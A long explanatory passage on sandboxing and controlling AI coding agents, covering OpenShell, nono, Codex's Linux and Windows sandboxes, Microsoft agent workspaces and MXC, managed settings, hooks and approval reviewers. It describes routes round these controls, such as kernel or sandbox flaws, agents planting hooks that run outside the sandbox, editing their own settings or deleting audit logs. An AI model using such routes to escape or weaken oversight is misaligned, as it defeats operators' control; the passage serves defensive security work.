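Many containers run their programs as root by default, which can put the host at risk. Unless the container has a user namespace, its root account has the same user ID, 0, as root on the host. Container root is usually weaker than host root, because container tools remove some capabilities and hide most of the host's files. But if the operator shares a host directory with the container, the kernel treats container root as the owner of root's files there. A process that escapes from the container may also still be root.

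A user namespace changes this by translating account numbers. Account 0 in the container might correspond to account 100000 on the host, which owns nothing important. The process can still have capabilities, but they apply only to resources that belong to the namespace. Even the broad CAP_SYS_ADMIN gives it no general power over the host.

OpenShell never runs the agent as root, so the translation is a second barrier in case the agent escapes. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, OpenShell offers user namespaces but leaves them off by default. They need fairly recent software, and NVIDIA hasn't verified that they work with its component that gives containers access to graphics processors. Operators who run models on those processors may therefore be slow to turn the namespaces on. Podman instead runs the containers under an ordinary host account.

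OpenShell also stops the agent from creating user namespaces. A process has full capabilities in a user namespace it creates. These don't extend to the host, but they let the process call parts of the kernel that ordinary users normally can't reach. Flaws in that code have given ordinary users root on real systems.

### nono and Codex

nono is an open-source tool that does without a container. As Help Net Security's *Nono* explains, it applies Landlock to the agent's process on Linux and uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into Apple's operating system, on macOS. The limits last for the life of the process. This is much easier to add to an existing laptop setup than OpenShell, but the agent keeps its user's identity, so protection depends on the rules covering everything that identity can reach. nono also gives each tool a substitute for any real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts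 the real one only in requests to approved services.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a different mechanism on each operating system, including separate accounts on Windows. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which can restrict each command's access to files and the network. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a small program that creates namespaces and assembles a limited view of the file system. In Docs.rs' *zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.3.3*, third-party code that appears to derive from Codex, bubblewrap restricts files, the process applies `no_new_privs` and seccomp to itself, and Landlock remains only as a backup.

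Bubblewrap usually needs permission to create a user namespace, which some systems deny to ordinary users for the same reason that OpenShell does. A change recorded in *linux-sandbox*, a copy of part of Codex's source code, dealt with an earlier form of this problem. If the system blocked the creation of namespaces, Codex skipped its read-only mounts and continued with Landlock alone. This kept some protection in place, but it meant that the sandbox was not the same on every machine.

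Neither tool needs to run the agent under a separate account on Linux. Both can still stop a command from becoming root through `sudo`, as long as nobody starts the agent as root.

### The shared kernel and virtual machines

The main objection to all these sandboxes is that the agent still makes requests to the kernel that protects the rest of the machine. A flaw in any part of the kernel that the agent can reach (the attack surface) may let the agent disable the checks. OpenShell's filters block about two dozen of Linux's several hundred system calls outright.

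The Linux kernel is also much larger than the supervisor that Anderson's panel considered too big to verify. It has tens of millions of lines of source code. Much of that is for hardware that a particular machine doesn't have, but the rest is still far too large to verify completely. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can escape from containers, and some models have escaped from containers with known flaws or careless settings.

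The sandbox software can have flaws too. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's record of a vulnerability in OpenShell that could let an attacker escape from the sandbox and gain privileges. NVIDIA published the record on 25 August 2026 with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. The score is based on an attacker who has limited access and needs no help from anyone else, and an agent manipulated by a malicious document could fit that description. According to the record, the vulnerability came from the way OpenShell searched for a file or program it needed. The record lists no kernel flaw.

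On the same day, NVIDIA published a second vulnerability with the same score. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026), the part of OpenShell that creates sandboxes had an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule about permission lists is meant to avoid this weakness. Both vulnerabilities affected versions up to 0.0.33, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encouraged users to install updates. Five months earlier, NVIDIA had promised "no path to privilege escalation" on its marketing page. The rules against root were in place at the time, but they depended on other code working correctly.

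A virtual machine avoids the problem of a shared kernel by giving the agent its own. OpenShell offers this as an option called MicroVM. The agent's system calls go to the virtual machine's kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel becomes root only inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it would need another flaw, either in the software that runs the virtual machine or in the channel to the supervisor. These also contain bugs, but they usually expose far less code to the agent than a full kernel does.

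Keeping the supervisor outside the virtual machine is especially useful when an agent has root inside it. OpenShell's virtual machines have no network device, and the supervisor runs on the host. An agent with root could interfere with the runtime and lie about which program was making a request, so rules that depend on the program's identity would be unreliable. The supervisor could still refuse a connection to a forbidden address, because the agent has no other route out.

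The extra protection requires a host processor that supports virtualisation. Each sandbox also needs its own allocation of memory and virtual processors, so a server can usually hold fewer of these sandboxes than containers. Access to graphics processors requires different virtual machine software, which OpenShell supports only on Linux. OpenShell never selects the virtual machine option automatically, so an operator who accepts the defaults gets a container.

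For an agent that only edits a project on a developer's own laptop, a container with the current restrictions may be a reasonable compromise. The case for a virtual machine is stronger when the agent runs unknown code, needs root for its work, or shares a host with other people's data. But a virtual machine doesn't restrict what the agent does with the files and credentials it receives. If an operator shares the real audit directory with write access, the agent can delete the log, however well the underlying kernel is protected.

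## Separate Windows accounts for agents: OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's agent workspace

Linux has Landlock and seccomp for restricting an agent. Windows has sandboxing features, but OpenAI found none that suited a coding agent working on a developer's real files, so it built a sandbox for Codex by combining parts of Windows that serve other purposes. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* gives an engineer's account of the work, including a first version whose network limits were too weak to keep.

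When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on full access and let Codex run anything without asking. On macOS and Linux, Codex could already run with limits. By default it could read almost any file, write only in the workspace (the directory where the user started it) and use the internet only if the user allowed it. OpenAI wanted Windows to enforce the same limits on every command and every process that a command started.

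### The Windows tools OpenAI rejected

AppContainer is the sandbox built into Windows for apps whose access needs are known exactly in advance. Wiesen regarded it as a real operating-system boundary, but nobody can list in advance everything a coding agent will need. In one task, the agent may run Git, Python, a package manager, several build tools and any other program the model chooses.

Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that opens a fresh desktop and discards everything when the session ends. It isolates programs more strongly than AppContainer and runs far more software. But Codex has to work on the user's own project with the user's own tools, which a separate machine lacks until someone sets up a way to share them. Windows Home editions also don't include Windows Sandbox, so many users could not have run it.

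The third candidate was integrity levels. Windows labels processes and objects as low, medium or high by how trusted they are, and a process can't write to an object with a higher level than its own, even if the object's ordinary permissions would allow it. OpenAI considered running Codex at low integrity and relabelling the workspace as low, so that Windows would block writes everywhere else. The plan needed no administrator approval.

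Its flaw was that the label isn't specific to Codex, so every low-integrity process on the machine could have written to the relabelled workspace. Low integrity is the level for software that Windows trusts least. OpenAI would have protected the rest of the disk but left the developer's source code open to changes by that software.

### One identifier and two checks

Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier, or SID. For example, the local administrators group has the SID S-1-5-32-544. Each login session also gets its own SID. Files and folders have access control lists that specify each SID's permissions. SIDs correspond to the row names in Anderson's table of subjects and objects.

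Windows also accepts synthetic SIDs, which belong to no real user or group but can still appear in access control lists. OpenAI created one called `sandbox-write`, which gave the sandbox its own entry in these lists. The sandbox's permissions could then be narrower than the developer's without a new account.

The other component was a special kind of token. A token is the object that Windows attaches to a process to define its identity and privileges. Codex started commands with a write-restricted token, which contains an additional list of SIDs and makes Windows check each write twice:

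1. The user's own account must have permission to write.
2. At least one SID on the additional list must have permission too.

The list contained `Everyone` (a group that covers all users), the SID of the current login session, and `sandbox-write`. The sandbox's setup gave `sandbox-write` permission to write, execute and delete in the workspace and in any other folders the user had marked writable. It then denied that SID write access to the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders.

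Suppose a developer called Ana starts Codex in `C:\Users\Ana\shop`. The table follows four attempted writes through the two checks.

| File | Check on Ana's account | Check on the additional list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C:\Users\Ana\shop\prices.py` | Pass | Pass: `sandbox-write` has permission | Write succeeds |
| `C:\Users\Ana\shop\.git\config` | Pass | Fail: setup denied `sandbox-write` | Write fails |
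| `C:\Users\Ana\Documents\tax.xlsx` | Pass | Fail: no SID on the list has permission | Write fails |
| `D:\shared\notes.txt`, in a folder that `Everyone` can change | Pass | Pass: `Everyone` has permission | Write succeeds |

Ana could make all four changes herself, so without the second check her agent could too. The last row shows a weakness, because the file is outside the workspace. OpenAI's user documentation, *Windows*, says that Codex may warn about folders that `Everyone` can write to, since the sandbox can't fully protect them. OpenAI recommends removing that permission where possible.

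Protecting `.git` safeguards the project's history and also stops the agent from adding scripts there that Git runs automatically. Ana could otherwise trigger such a script later, outside the sandbox and with all her permissions. The `.codex` folder can contain settings for Codex itself, including some of the permission rules described in a later section.

These restrictions rely on access control lists, so they are slow to apply to some workspaces and awkward to change. On Windows, Codex has to edit the permissions on the developer's real files, whereas on macOS it can generate a different rule file for each run. The Windows edits affect only the sandbox as long as nothing else uses the synthetic SID.

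### Why a firewall rule needed a separate account

OpenAI wanted the first version to work without administrator rights, so it couldn't use Windows Firewall, because adding firewall rules generally requires those rights. Instead, Codex gave each command environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Some directed web traffic to an address on the local machine where nothing would answer, and another made Git's SSH connections fail immediately. Codex also placed dummy versions of two remote-access programs where Windows would find them before the real ones.

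These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but only because those tools used the settings. A program that ignored the settings or opened its own connection could still reach the internet, so in Anderson's terms the check was not always invoked. Wiesen calls the limits "advisory" and writes that they were not designed to hold against hostile code. Many harmless programs would also have got past them.

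A firewall could block the connections whatever the program did, but OpenAI couldn't write a rule that covered Codex's commands and nothing else. Wiesen goes through the possibilities:

- A rule for `codex.exe` would restrict only the harness. Git and Python are separate programs, and the rule would not cover them when Codex started them.
- A rule for `python.exe` would also block the Python programs that Ana ran herself.
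- A rule for a port or an address would restrict the wrong thing, since OpenAI wanted to block all outbound traffic from certain processes.
- A rule for the user would cut off Ana, because the commands ran under her account.

Windows Firewall also can't match a rule to a SID on a token's additional list, so it couldn't distinguish the sandbox's network traffic from Ana's own, even though the sandbox was a separate subject for file writes. Applying different firewall rules to the sandbox's commands required running them under another account, which only an administrator can create.

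### Two sandbox accounts

The current design creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic, but only for the offline account. Commands still run with a write-restricted token whose additional list has the same kinds of SID, so Windows still checks each write twice. The first check now applies to the sandbox account instead of Ana's.

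A separate setup program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, does the work that needs administrator rights. Windows shows its usual prompt for administrator approval. The program then creates the synthetic SID and the two accounts if they don't exist, stores the accounts' credentials, and adds the firewall rules or checks the existing ones. The main program, `codex.exe`, keeps running as an ordinary program under Ana's account.

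An administrator therefore uses these rights once, to set up the limits, and the agent never needs them. Someone may occasionally have to repeat the setup, for instance after moving a project or changing the machine's policies. The requirement for administrator rights had kept OpenAI from using the firewall, but it now helps OpenAI because a command run in an account without those rights generally can't remove the firewall rule.

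Codex has to log in to the sandbox accounts each time it runs a command, so it needs their credentials. The setup program encrypts these with the Windows Data Protection API and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them. Otherwise a command in the offline account might be able to log in as the online one and avoid the firewall rule.

Starting a command turned out to be harder than OpenAI expected. The first plan was for `codex.exe` to log in to the sandbox account, create a restricted token and start the command with it. Windows let it create the token, but a program running as Ana couldn't reliably start a process with a token from another account. OpenAI added a small program called the command runner, and the sequence became:

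1. `codex.exe`, running as Ana, starts the command runner under one of the sandbox accounts.
2. The runner opens its own token, which already belongs to the sandbox account, and makes a write-restricted version.
3. The runner starts the model's command with the restricted token. Any process the command starts has the same limits.

The runner briefly has the sandbox account's full permissions, but it is OpenAI's code, and the model's command doesn't start until the third step. `codex.exe` always has Ana's permissions. The sandbox restricts only what the harness runs, so a flaw in the harness could still expose everything Ana can reach.

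Windows users normally can't read each other's profile folders, but OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever Ana could. Setup therefore gives the sandbox accounts read access to her profile and to common system and program folders. This can take a long time, so it happens in the background. If a command still can't read a folder it needs, the user can give it read access to that folder for the session.

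Such wide read access makes the network limit more important, because many developers keep passwords and access keys in ordinary files in their profiles. A command in the offline account that reads one of these files can't send it directly to an outside server, but a command in the online account may be able to. A user who approves network access for a download may therefore also be allowing the command to send out passwords and keys.

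Codex's changes to folder permissions may also have affected other software. Gadget Hacks, a technology site, repeats complaints that SSH, the Vivaldi browser and a design program malfunctioned after the changes. These reports are secondhand, and OpenAI may have fixed the causes, but the SSH failures are plausible because SSH programs commonly reject a private key that other accounts can read.

### When setup fails

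Codex still includes the first design as a fallback. OpenAI calls the two versions "elevated" and "unelevated". The names are easy to misread because "elevated" refers to the administrator rights used during setup, and commands have less power in that mode than in the unelevated one. By default, both modes run commands on a private desktop, separate from the user's open windows.

If the elevated setup fails, Codex can switch to the unelevated sandbox, which has no separate account and only the weaker network limits. According to OpenAI, common causes of failure are a declined administrator prompt and company policies that forbid new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox accounts need. A company with strict rules for its laptops can therefore end up with the weaker sandbox. OpenAI recommends asking the IT department to allow the elevated setup.

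Users can also remove the limits themselves, since full access mode is still available. The design keeps an agent from needing administrator rights, but users can still grant them, and OpenAI tells anyone who needs commands with elevated permissions to start the Codex app as an administrator.

### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft's own design starts with a separate account for the agent. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) presented this design together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through applications as a person would. The agent runs under a standard account, the Windows term for one without administrator rights. Windows creates agent accounts only after someone turns the feature on.

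The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop that runs while the user does something else. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes this as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. Windows treats the agent much like a second person. One known issue is that when the user tries to shut down, Windows warns that someone else is still using the PC.

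The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Once on, it applies to every user of the machine, including standard users.

With the setting on, agents can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, users had to turn the whole feature off to keep agents out of these folders. Later preview builds let the user choose for each agent whether Windows always allows access, asks every time or always refuses. The choice covers the six folders as a group.

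Because this access includes writing, an agent allowed to tidy Downloads can also overwrite a file in Documents. For many people, those six folders hold most of their important files. A separate account protects the system and other users' files much better than it protects the files the agent's own user has shared. Agents can also reach any application installed for all users and any folder open to all authenticated users, a gap similar to the `Everyone` folders in Codex.

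Microsoft's principles forbid giving an agent more permissions than the user who started it, "including administrative rights". That rule alone might allow an administrator's agent to have administrator rights. The standard account is more restrictive because it lacks those rights no matter who starts the agent.

Another principle is that permissions should be specific and limited in time, but a user who selects "Allow always" grants access to six folders with no end date. Microsoft also wants administrators and the Windows system account to have no special access to an agent that belongs to someone else. That would be difficult to enforce fully, because Windows administrators can normally take ownership of other people's files.

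Agents in the workspace can use connectors, programs that link them to applications and system tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. By default, Windows runs the connectors in its registry under an agent account in a separate session. Microsoft says in pre-release developer documentation that connectors run this way can't directly reach the user's settings, credentials or open windows. They can reach the internet and, with permission, read the user's files.

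That permission belongs to the host application, the program the user interacts with directly, rather than to the connector that requested it. If a user lets one connector read files, every other connector in the same application can read them too. One of those could send the files elsewhere, which a command in Codex's offline account could not do directly. A separate setting lets connectors run with reduced protections for testing, which Microsoft warns may expose the machine to more threats.

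### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

The OpenID Foundation told NIST that logs attribute an agent's actions to the human user. Separate accounts also help with this problem, because Windows can record an agent's actions under the agent's own account name. By default, only administrators can clear the Windows security log, so an agent in a standard account can't erase it.

Microsoft gives each agent its own account, while Codex uses the same two accounts for all its commands, even when its Windows app is running several agents at once. The account name in a log entry, such as `CodexSandboxOffline`, therefore identifies Codex but not the task the command belonged to.

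Under Microsoft's principles, agents must also produce logs of their activities, and "Windows should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log." An investigator could then compare the two logs and look for actions that the agent left out of its own.

The sentence uses "should" and appears in a list of principles, not among the features that the setting enables. Microsoft's page doesn't explain how the log would work, where Windows would store it or for how long. Tamper evidence also wouldn't satisfy the second half of NIST's tenet, that the agent must be unable to alter the record. Microsoft (2025) later called the agent workspace "auditable", which is a weaker claim because people can audit ordinary logs too.

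### What was available in late 2026

Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a private preview of the agent workspace in November 2025. Microsoft's page on experimental features, last updated that December, still describes it as a preview. Microsoft has since moved its main effort to Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which it introduced in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) in June 2026 and made generally available on 7 October.

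MXC lets a developer list the files, applications and networks an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four kinds of container. Process containers are the lightest and suit short tasks such as running generated code. Session containers give an agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard, much as the agent workspace does. A third kind runs Linux tools on Windows, and a fourth, still experimental, uses small virtual machines.

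On Windows, process containers build on AppContainer, according to ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. OpenAI had rejected AppContainer because nobody could list a coding agent's needs in advance. MXC partly addresses this with two modes that record operations that break the rules. "Permissive" mode lets them go ahead, while "Learning" mode blocks them. A developer can use these records to build a list of what the agent needs before switching to ordinary enforcement. The list will still reflect only the tasks the developer tried, so an agent on a new task may be blocked from doing something it needs to do.

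Clubic lists Codex among the agents that support MXC but doesn't say which kind of container Codex uses. OpenAI may still use its own sandbox accounts even though Codex supports MXC.

During the preview, Microsoft warned in MXC's documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of notes on the software. Microsoft also said on GitHub that some network filtering was not yet supported on Windows. General availability means that Microsoft now considers MXC ready for customers, but independent attempts to break out of it would be better evidence than the vendor's judgement.

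In June, Microsoft wrote that Windows would attribute all activity in a session container to either a local account or an identity from Entra, its cloud identity service. The October release included the separate local account, which already makes it possible to distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's on a single machine. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported after the release that the Entra controls for this would come later.

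Clubic does not list the tamper-evident log among the released features. MXC's reports of blocked operations are for writing rules, and on Windows only process containers produce them, so there are no such reports for agents with their own accounts.

Windows 11 version 26H2, which Microsoft released around the same time, has two other relevant features. According to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026), "Administrator protection" grants administrator rights only when a task needs them and asks the user to confirm their identity. This could make it harder for an agent running in an administrator's own account to gain those rights unnoticed. The version also includes Sysmon, which records system events for detecting threats. Both features are off by default.

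MXC protects users only from agents whose developers have built it in, and only during tasks those agents run inside a container. Clubic reports that the agent can't change its own permissions, but the developer who writes them can make them as loose as he likes. Microsoft plans to let companies impose their own restrictions on process containers through Intune, its device management service. In October, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that this would be available "soon".

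## Who can change an agent's rules: managed settings in Codex and Claude Code

For a developer like Ana, Codex reads its sandbox rules mainly from `config.toml`, a settings file in the `.codex` folder of her home directory. One line in it sets how strict the sandbox is. An agent that could change that line wouldn't need to break out of the sandbox, because it could turn the sandbox off for Ana's next session. A limit therefore holds only if the agent can't change the file that defines it or the program that reads that file.

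Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both read settings from several places and rank them. Rules that an administrator installs rank highest, and they are usually stored where ordinary users can't edit them.

### Which settings take priority

The table shows the main locations on Linux, from highest priority to lowest. It draws on Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* and OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

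| Who sets it | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, as a fixed rule | `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` | `/etc/codex/requirements.toml` |
| Administrator, as a starting value | No separate file | `/etc/codex/managed_config.toml` |
| Whoever starts the session | `--settings` option | `--config` option |
| One person, for one project | `.claude/settings.local.json` | No separate file |
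| Everyone on a project | `.claude/settings.json` | `.codex/config.toml` |
| One person, for all projects | `~/.claude/settings.json` | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| Administrator, as a default that users and projects can override | No separate file | `/etc/codex/config.toml` |

The directory `/etc/codex` can hold both the strongest and the weakest Codex settings. Users and projects cannot override `requirements.toml`, but their settings take precedence over the ordinary settings in `/etc/codex`. If a company puts its sandbox rule in the ordinary settings, users and projects can override it.

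In both products, a project's settings override the user's own. This lets a team share one set of rules, but it is risky when Ana downloads a project from a stranger, so both products ask whether she trusts the folder. OpenAI's *Config basics* says that Codex skips the project's configuration, hooks and rules if she marks the folder as untrusted. Claude Code applies the permissions granted by the project's shared file only after she trusts the folder.

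Claude Code also does not accept some values from project files, such as `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips approval prompts. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could turn this mode on, including one in a downloaded project. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026) records a related flaw, since fixed, in how Codex handled configuration files in a malicious folder.

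Some settings are lists, such as the commands an agent may run without asking. Claude Code combines these lists from all the settings files. When Ana answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code adds the command to her local project file, and the permission usually covers the whole repository.

Claude Code reloads most settings as soon as a settings file changes, so a process with write access to one of these files could loosen the rules of a running session. A company can have Claude Code run a custom command, such as one that sends an alert, whenever it detects such a change.

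### Rules that users can't override

OpenAI gives administrators two mechanisms. Managed defaults are starting values, which Ana can change during a session and which Codex restores the next time it starts. Requirements are fixed. If one of her settings conflicts with a requirement, Codex chooses a value that complies and tells her. A short requirements file might look like this:

```toml
# /etc/codex/requirements.toml

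# No session without a sandbox
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]

# No session that never asks for approval
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]

# Keep private SSH keys from the agent
[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["~/.ssh"]
```

On Windows, the last rule stops Codex's own file tools from reading the folder, but a shell command can still read it. Li and colleagues found the same kind of gap for writes.

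In Claude Code, a managed setting overrides the same setting anywhere else, but Ana can still add her own entries to settings that are lists. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects, including prohibitions. An administrator who turns it on therefore has to copy any prohibition worth keeping into the managed settings.

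Administrators can deliver Claude Code's managed settings from Anthropic's servers, through device management software, or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores the rest, except for certain keys, many of them security-related.

By default, Claude Code applies managed settings only from the highest-ranked source. For example, a security team might install a settings file on every laptop to stop the agent from reading password files. If another team later uses Anthropic's online console to choose a default model, the laptops stop applying the prohibition because the console ranks higher. Claude Code shows no warning, although its `/status` command lists the skipped source. An optional setting makes Claude Code combine the sources. Codex combines its sources by default, one field at a time.

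The products also differ in what happens when they can't load a policy. Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers and keep a signed copy. If the fetch fails and there is no valid copy, Codex continues without those requirements. A company that needs a guarantee that its requirements will apply should also install a requirements file on the machine, which doesn't depend on a connection.

Claude Code refuses to start if its managed file contains invalid JSON. But if the operating system won't let it read the file, and no other administrator-controlled source supplies a policy, it starts without one. An administrator who makes the file readable only by root to protect it may therefore turn the policy off by accident. Claude Code handles a damaged list of prohibitions more cautiously, withholding the permissions in the same block while it can't read the list.

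**Administrator rights.** Anthropic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the managed settings. Device management software can restore the settings on a schedule, but the edits may remain until the next restore. An agent with root access could make the same edits.

Some locations have no such protection. On Windows, Codex keeps its managed defaults in the user's own `.codex` folder. Claude Code accepts a policy from a part of the Windows registry that the user can edit, but only if no administrator has supplied one.

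Managed settings also apply only to the program that reads them. If Ana installs a different coding agent, the Claude Code settings have no effect on it. A Claude Code session on Anthropic's cloud machines doesn't read the policy file on her laptop either, so a company has to apply its settings to those sessions through the server.

**Log export settings.** Codex can export a log of its tool results and approval decisions, but doesn't by default. OpenAI recommends controlling the export through managed defaults, the weaker of its two mechanisms. Claude Code ignores most telemetry export settings in project files, but accepts a few values that turn the export off. Managed settings outrank project settings, so an administrator who relies on that log should set the export there.

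### Codex's default permissions

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a newer way to set limits that was still in beta in June 2026. Each profile is a named set of file and network rules. Codex has three built-in profiles: `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`. The `:workspace` profile corresponds to Codex's usual default, under which commands can read widely, write only in the workspace and make no network connections.

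Codex recommends this level of access for folders under version control, and read-only access for others. OpenAI doesn't explain why on its security page, but a developer can undo bad edits far more easily when Git has kept the earlier versions. The workspace also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`.

On Linux, macOS and Windows, the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders and everything inside them stay read-only. In some projects, `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, and according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex protects that directory too.

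A user can write a custom profile, and the safest way is to extend a built-in one:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"     # keeps .codex read-only

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"secrets" = "deny"         # no reading or writing here
```

A profile written from scratch has only the protections its author remembered to include. If an older `sandbox_mode` setting remains in any active settings file, including a project's, Codex uses that setting and ignores the profile.

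OpenAI (2026) published part of the configuration its own staff use, which makes all of `~/development` writable. The documented protection covers `.git` and `.codex` at the top of a writable directory. Anyone who copies OpenAI's setting should check whether the protection also covers the `.git` folders of separate projects further down.

### When a settings file runs commands

Coding agents often support hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as before each tool call. Developers use them to format code or check a command before it runs. A hook is a few lines in a settings file, so adding one looks like any other edit.

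NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness often runs hooks outside the sandbox. An agent that can write only text files could therefore add a hook that the harness would later run with all of Ana's permissions. The sandbox would have worked correctly, since it allowed only a write to a file in the workspace. If Ana then shared the project, the hook could also reach everyone who downloaded it.

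Settings that start connectors carry the same risk because they can also contain commands. Instruction files usually contain no commands, so the risk is less direct, but an attacker who gets text into one can influence the agent in every later session.

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, wants agents to be blocked from modifying any of these files, wherever they are, even if the user approves the change. A person who wants a new hook would have to edit the file themselves. The team treats this as one of three mandatory controls, alongside limits on network connections and on writes outside the workspace.

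Codex mostly follows this rule by making its `.codex` folder read-only. However, this protection applies only to commands inside the sandbox, and a user can approve a command to run outside it. Ana might then allow a change to her settings without noticing it among the other things the command does. NVIDIA's stricter rule is justified because few tasks require an agent to edit its own settings.

Companies can also set Codex to run only the hooks that an administrator has defined in the requirements file. Codex doesn't install the scripts those hooks call, so the administrator has to place them on each machine. The folder that holds the scripts needs the same protection as the requirements file, because if Ana's account can edit it, Codex will run whatever someone has put there.

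None of this can cover every file that later runs as a program. An agent that writes software has to edit build steps and test scripts, and Ana may run those in her own terminal, outside any sandbox. OpenAI advises users to treat these edits as sensitive. A coding agent can't do its job if they are blocked, so Ana has to review the changes or run the edited files in a sandbox too. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole code editor, including its hooks and connectors. Fewer things would then run with Ana's full permissions.

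### Sandboxes and approval prompts

A sandbox limits what a command can do, while an approval policy specifies when the agent must stop and ask a person. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats them as separate controls, and Codex users can set them independently. With the approval policy `never`, Codex doesn't ask for approval under any sandbox setting. It changes no files if the sandbox is read-only, but with full access it can change anything Ana can.

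By default, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs something outside it, such as a network connection. The approval prompt is a request for an exception, and its value depends on whether the person reads it.

NVIDIA and NIST are both concerned that people who see many prompts start to approve them without review. OpenAI considers reducing this fatigue one of the main reasons to have a sandbox. If ordinary edits and tests need no approval, Ana is more likely to pay attention to the few prompts that remain.

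OpenAI and NVIDIA disagree about how much one approval should cover. OpenAI lets users approve a type of action for the rest of a session. NVIDIA wants a new approval each time an action would break the sandbox's limits, and considers a single approval for repeated actions inadequate. NVIDIA's approach is safer only if such requests are rare, because frequent requests cause the approval fatigue it is meant to avoid.

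Administrators and users can also write rules for particular commands. OpenAI's staff, for example, let Codex view pull requests (proposed code changes) outside the sandbox without asking. These rules match the beginning of a command, so they work best for simple commands with predictable effects. The harness can't detect when a running program starts other programs, and NVIDIA notes that attackers often use an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Command rules are therefore a poor substitute for a sandbox, though they are useful alongside it.

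### Automatic reviewers

In April 2026, OpenAI added a second model that can answer approval requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a safer alternative to full access for people tired of approval prompts.

When Codex needs to leave the sandbox, it sends the planned action and some recent context to the reviewer. The reviewer looks for harms such as data theft, destructive actions and lasting damage to security settings. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions if policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough evidence that the user authorised them, and critical-risk actions are always denied under the policy. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user.

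OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same. The reviewer sees only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary and certain calls to outside tools, so it would not catch the agent deleting the wrong file in the workspace.

OpenAI reported that sessions with Auto-review stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Most actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved around 99% of the actions that did need review.

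That figure is hard to interpret by itself. Most requests to leave a sandbox, such as those to download a software package, are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them. But a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The share of dangerous requests the reviewer stops matters more. OpenAI reported good results in its own tests of dangerous actions, but claimed only that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped.

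The 99% figure also doesn't measure how often people themselves approve prompts, so we can't tell from it whether the model is stricter than a tired developer. The model doesn't get tired, but it may read the same malicious text that misled the agent.

The reviewer's instructions are also part of the policy, so they need protection. Users can write their own in a local settings file, but an administrator's version takes precedence. OpenAI's published configuration turns on the reviewer in `config.toml` and bans full access in `requirements.toml`. With only those files, a user could go back to answering prompts themselves but couldn't turn off the sandbox.

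### Checks within the agent's reach

Protecting the rules doesn't help if the program that enforces them is open to tampering. Researchers at the company Accomplish found two flaws of this kind in Codex, which were disclosed in September 2026. According to IlSoftware.it, part of the enforcement mechanism was inside the environment it was supposed to restrict. The mechanism therefore failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

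One flaw, in the desktop app, let code in the sandbox cause commands to run outside it. This worked even in read-only mode, so a company that had imposed that mode through managed requirements would still have been vulnerable. The other flaw, in the command-line version, could extend the agent's write access beyond the project without an approval prompt.

OpenAI fixed both problems within eight days of the report, but the fixes protect only users who install them. Claude Code lets administrators require updates by setting a minimum version. Older copies then won't start, but a session that is already running can continue on the old version for weeks.

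## Research designs for administrative work without root

Some organisations use agents to install software, restart services and repair servers. On an ordinary machine these jobs need root, so an administrator may reasonably object that an agent can't do them without it.

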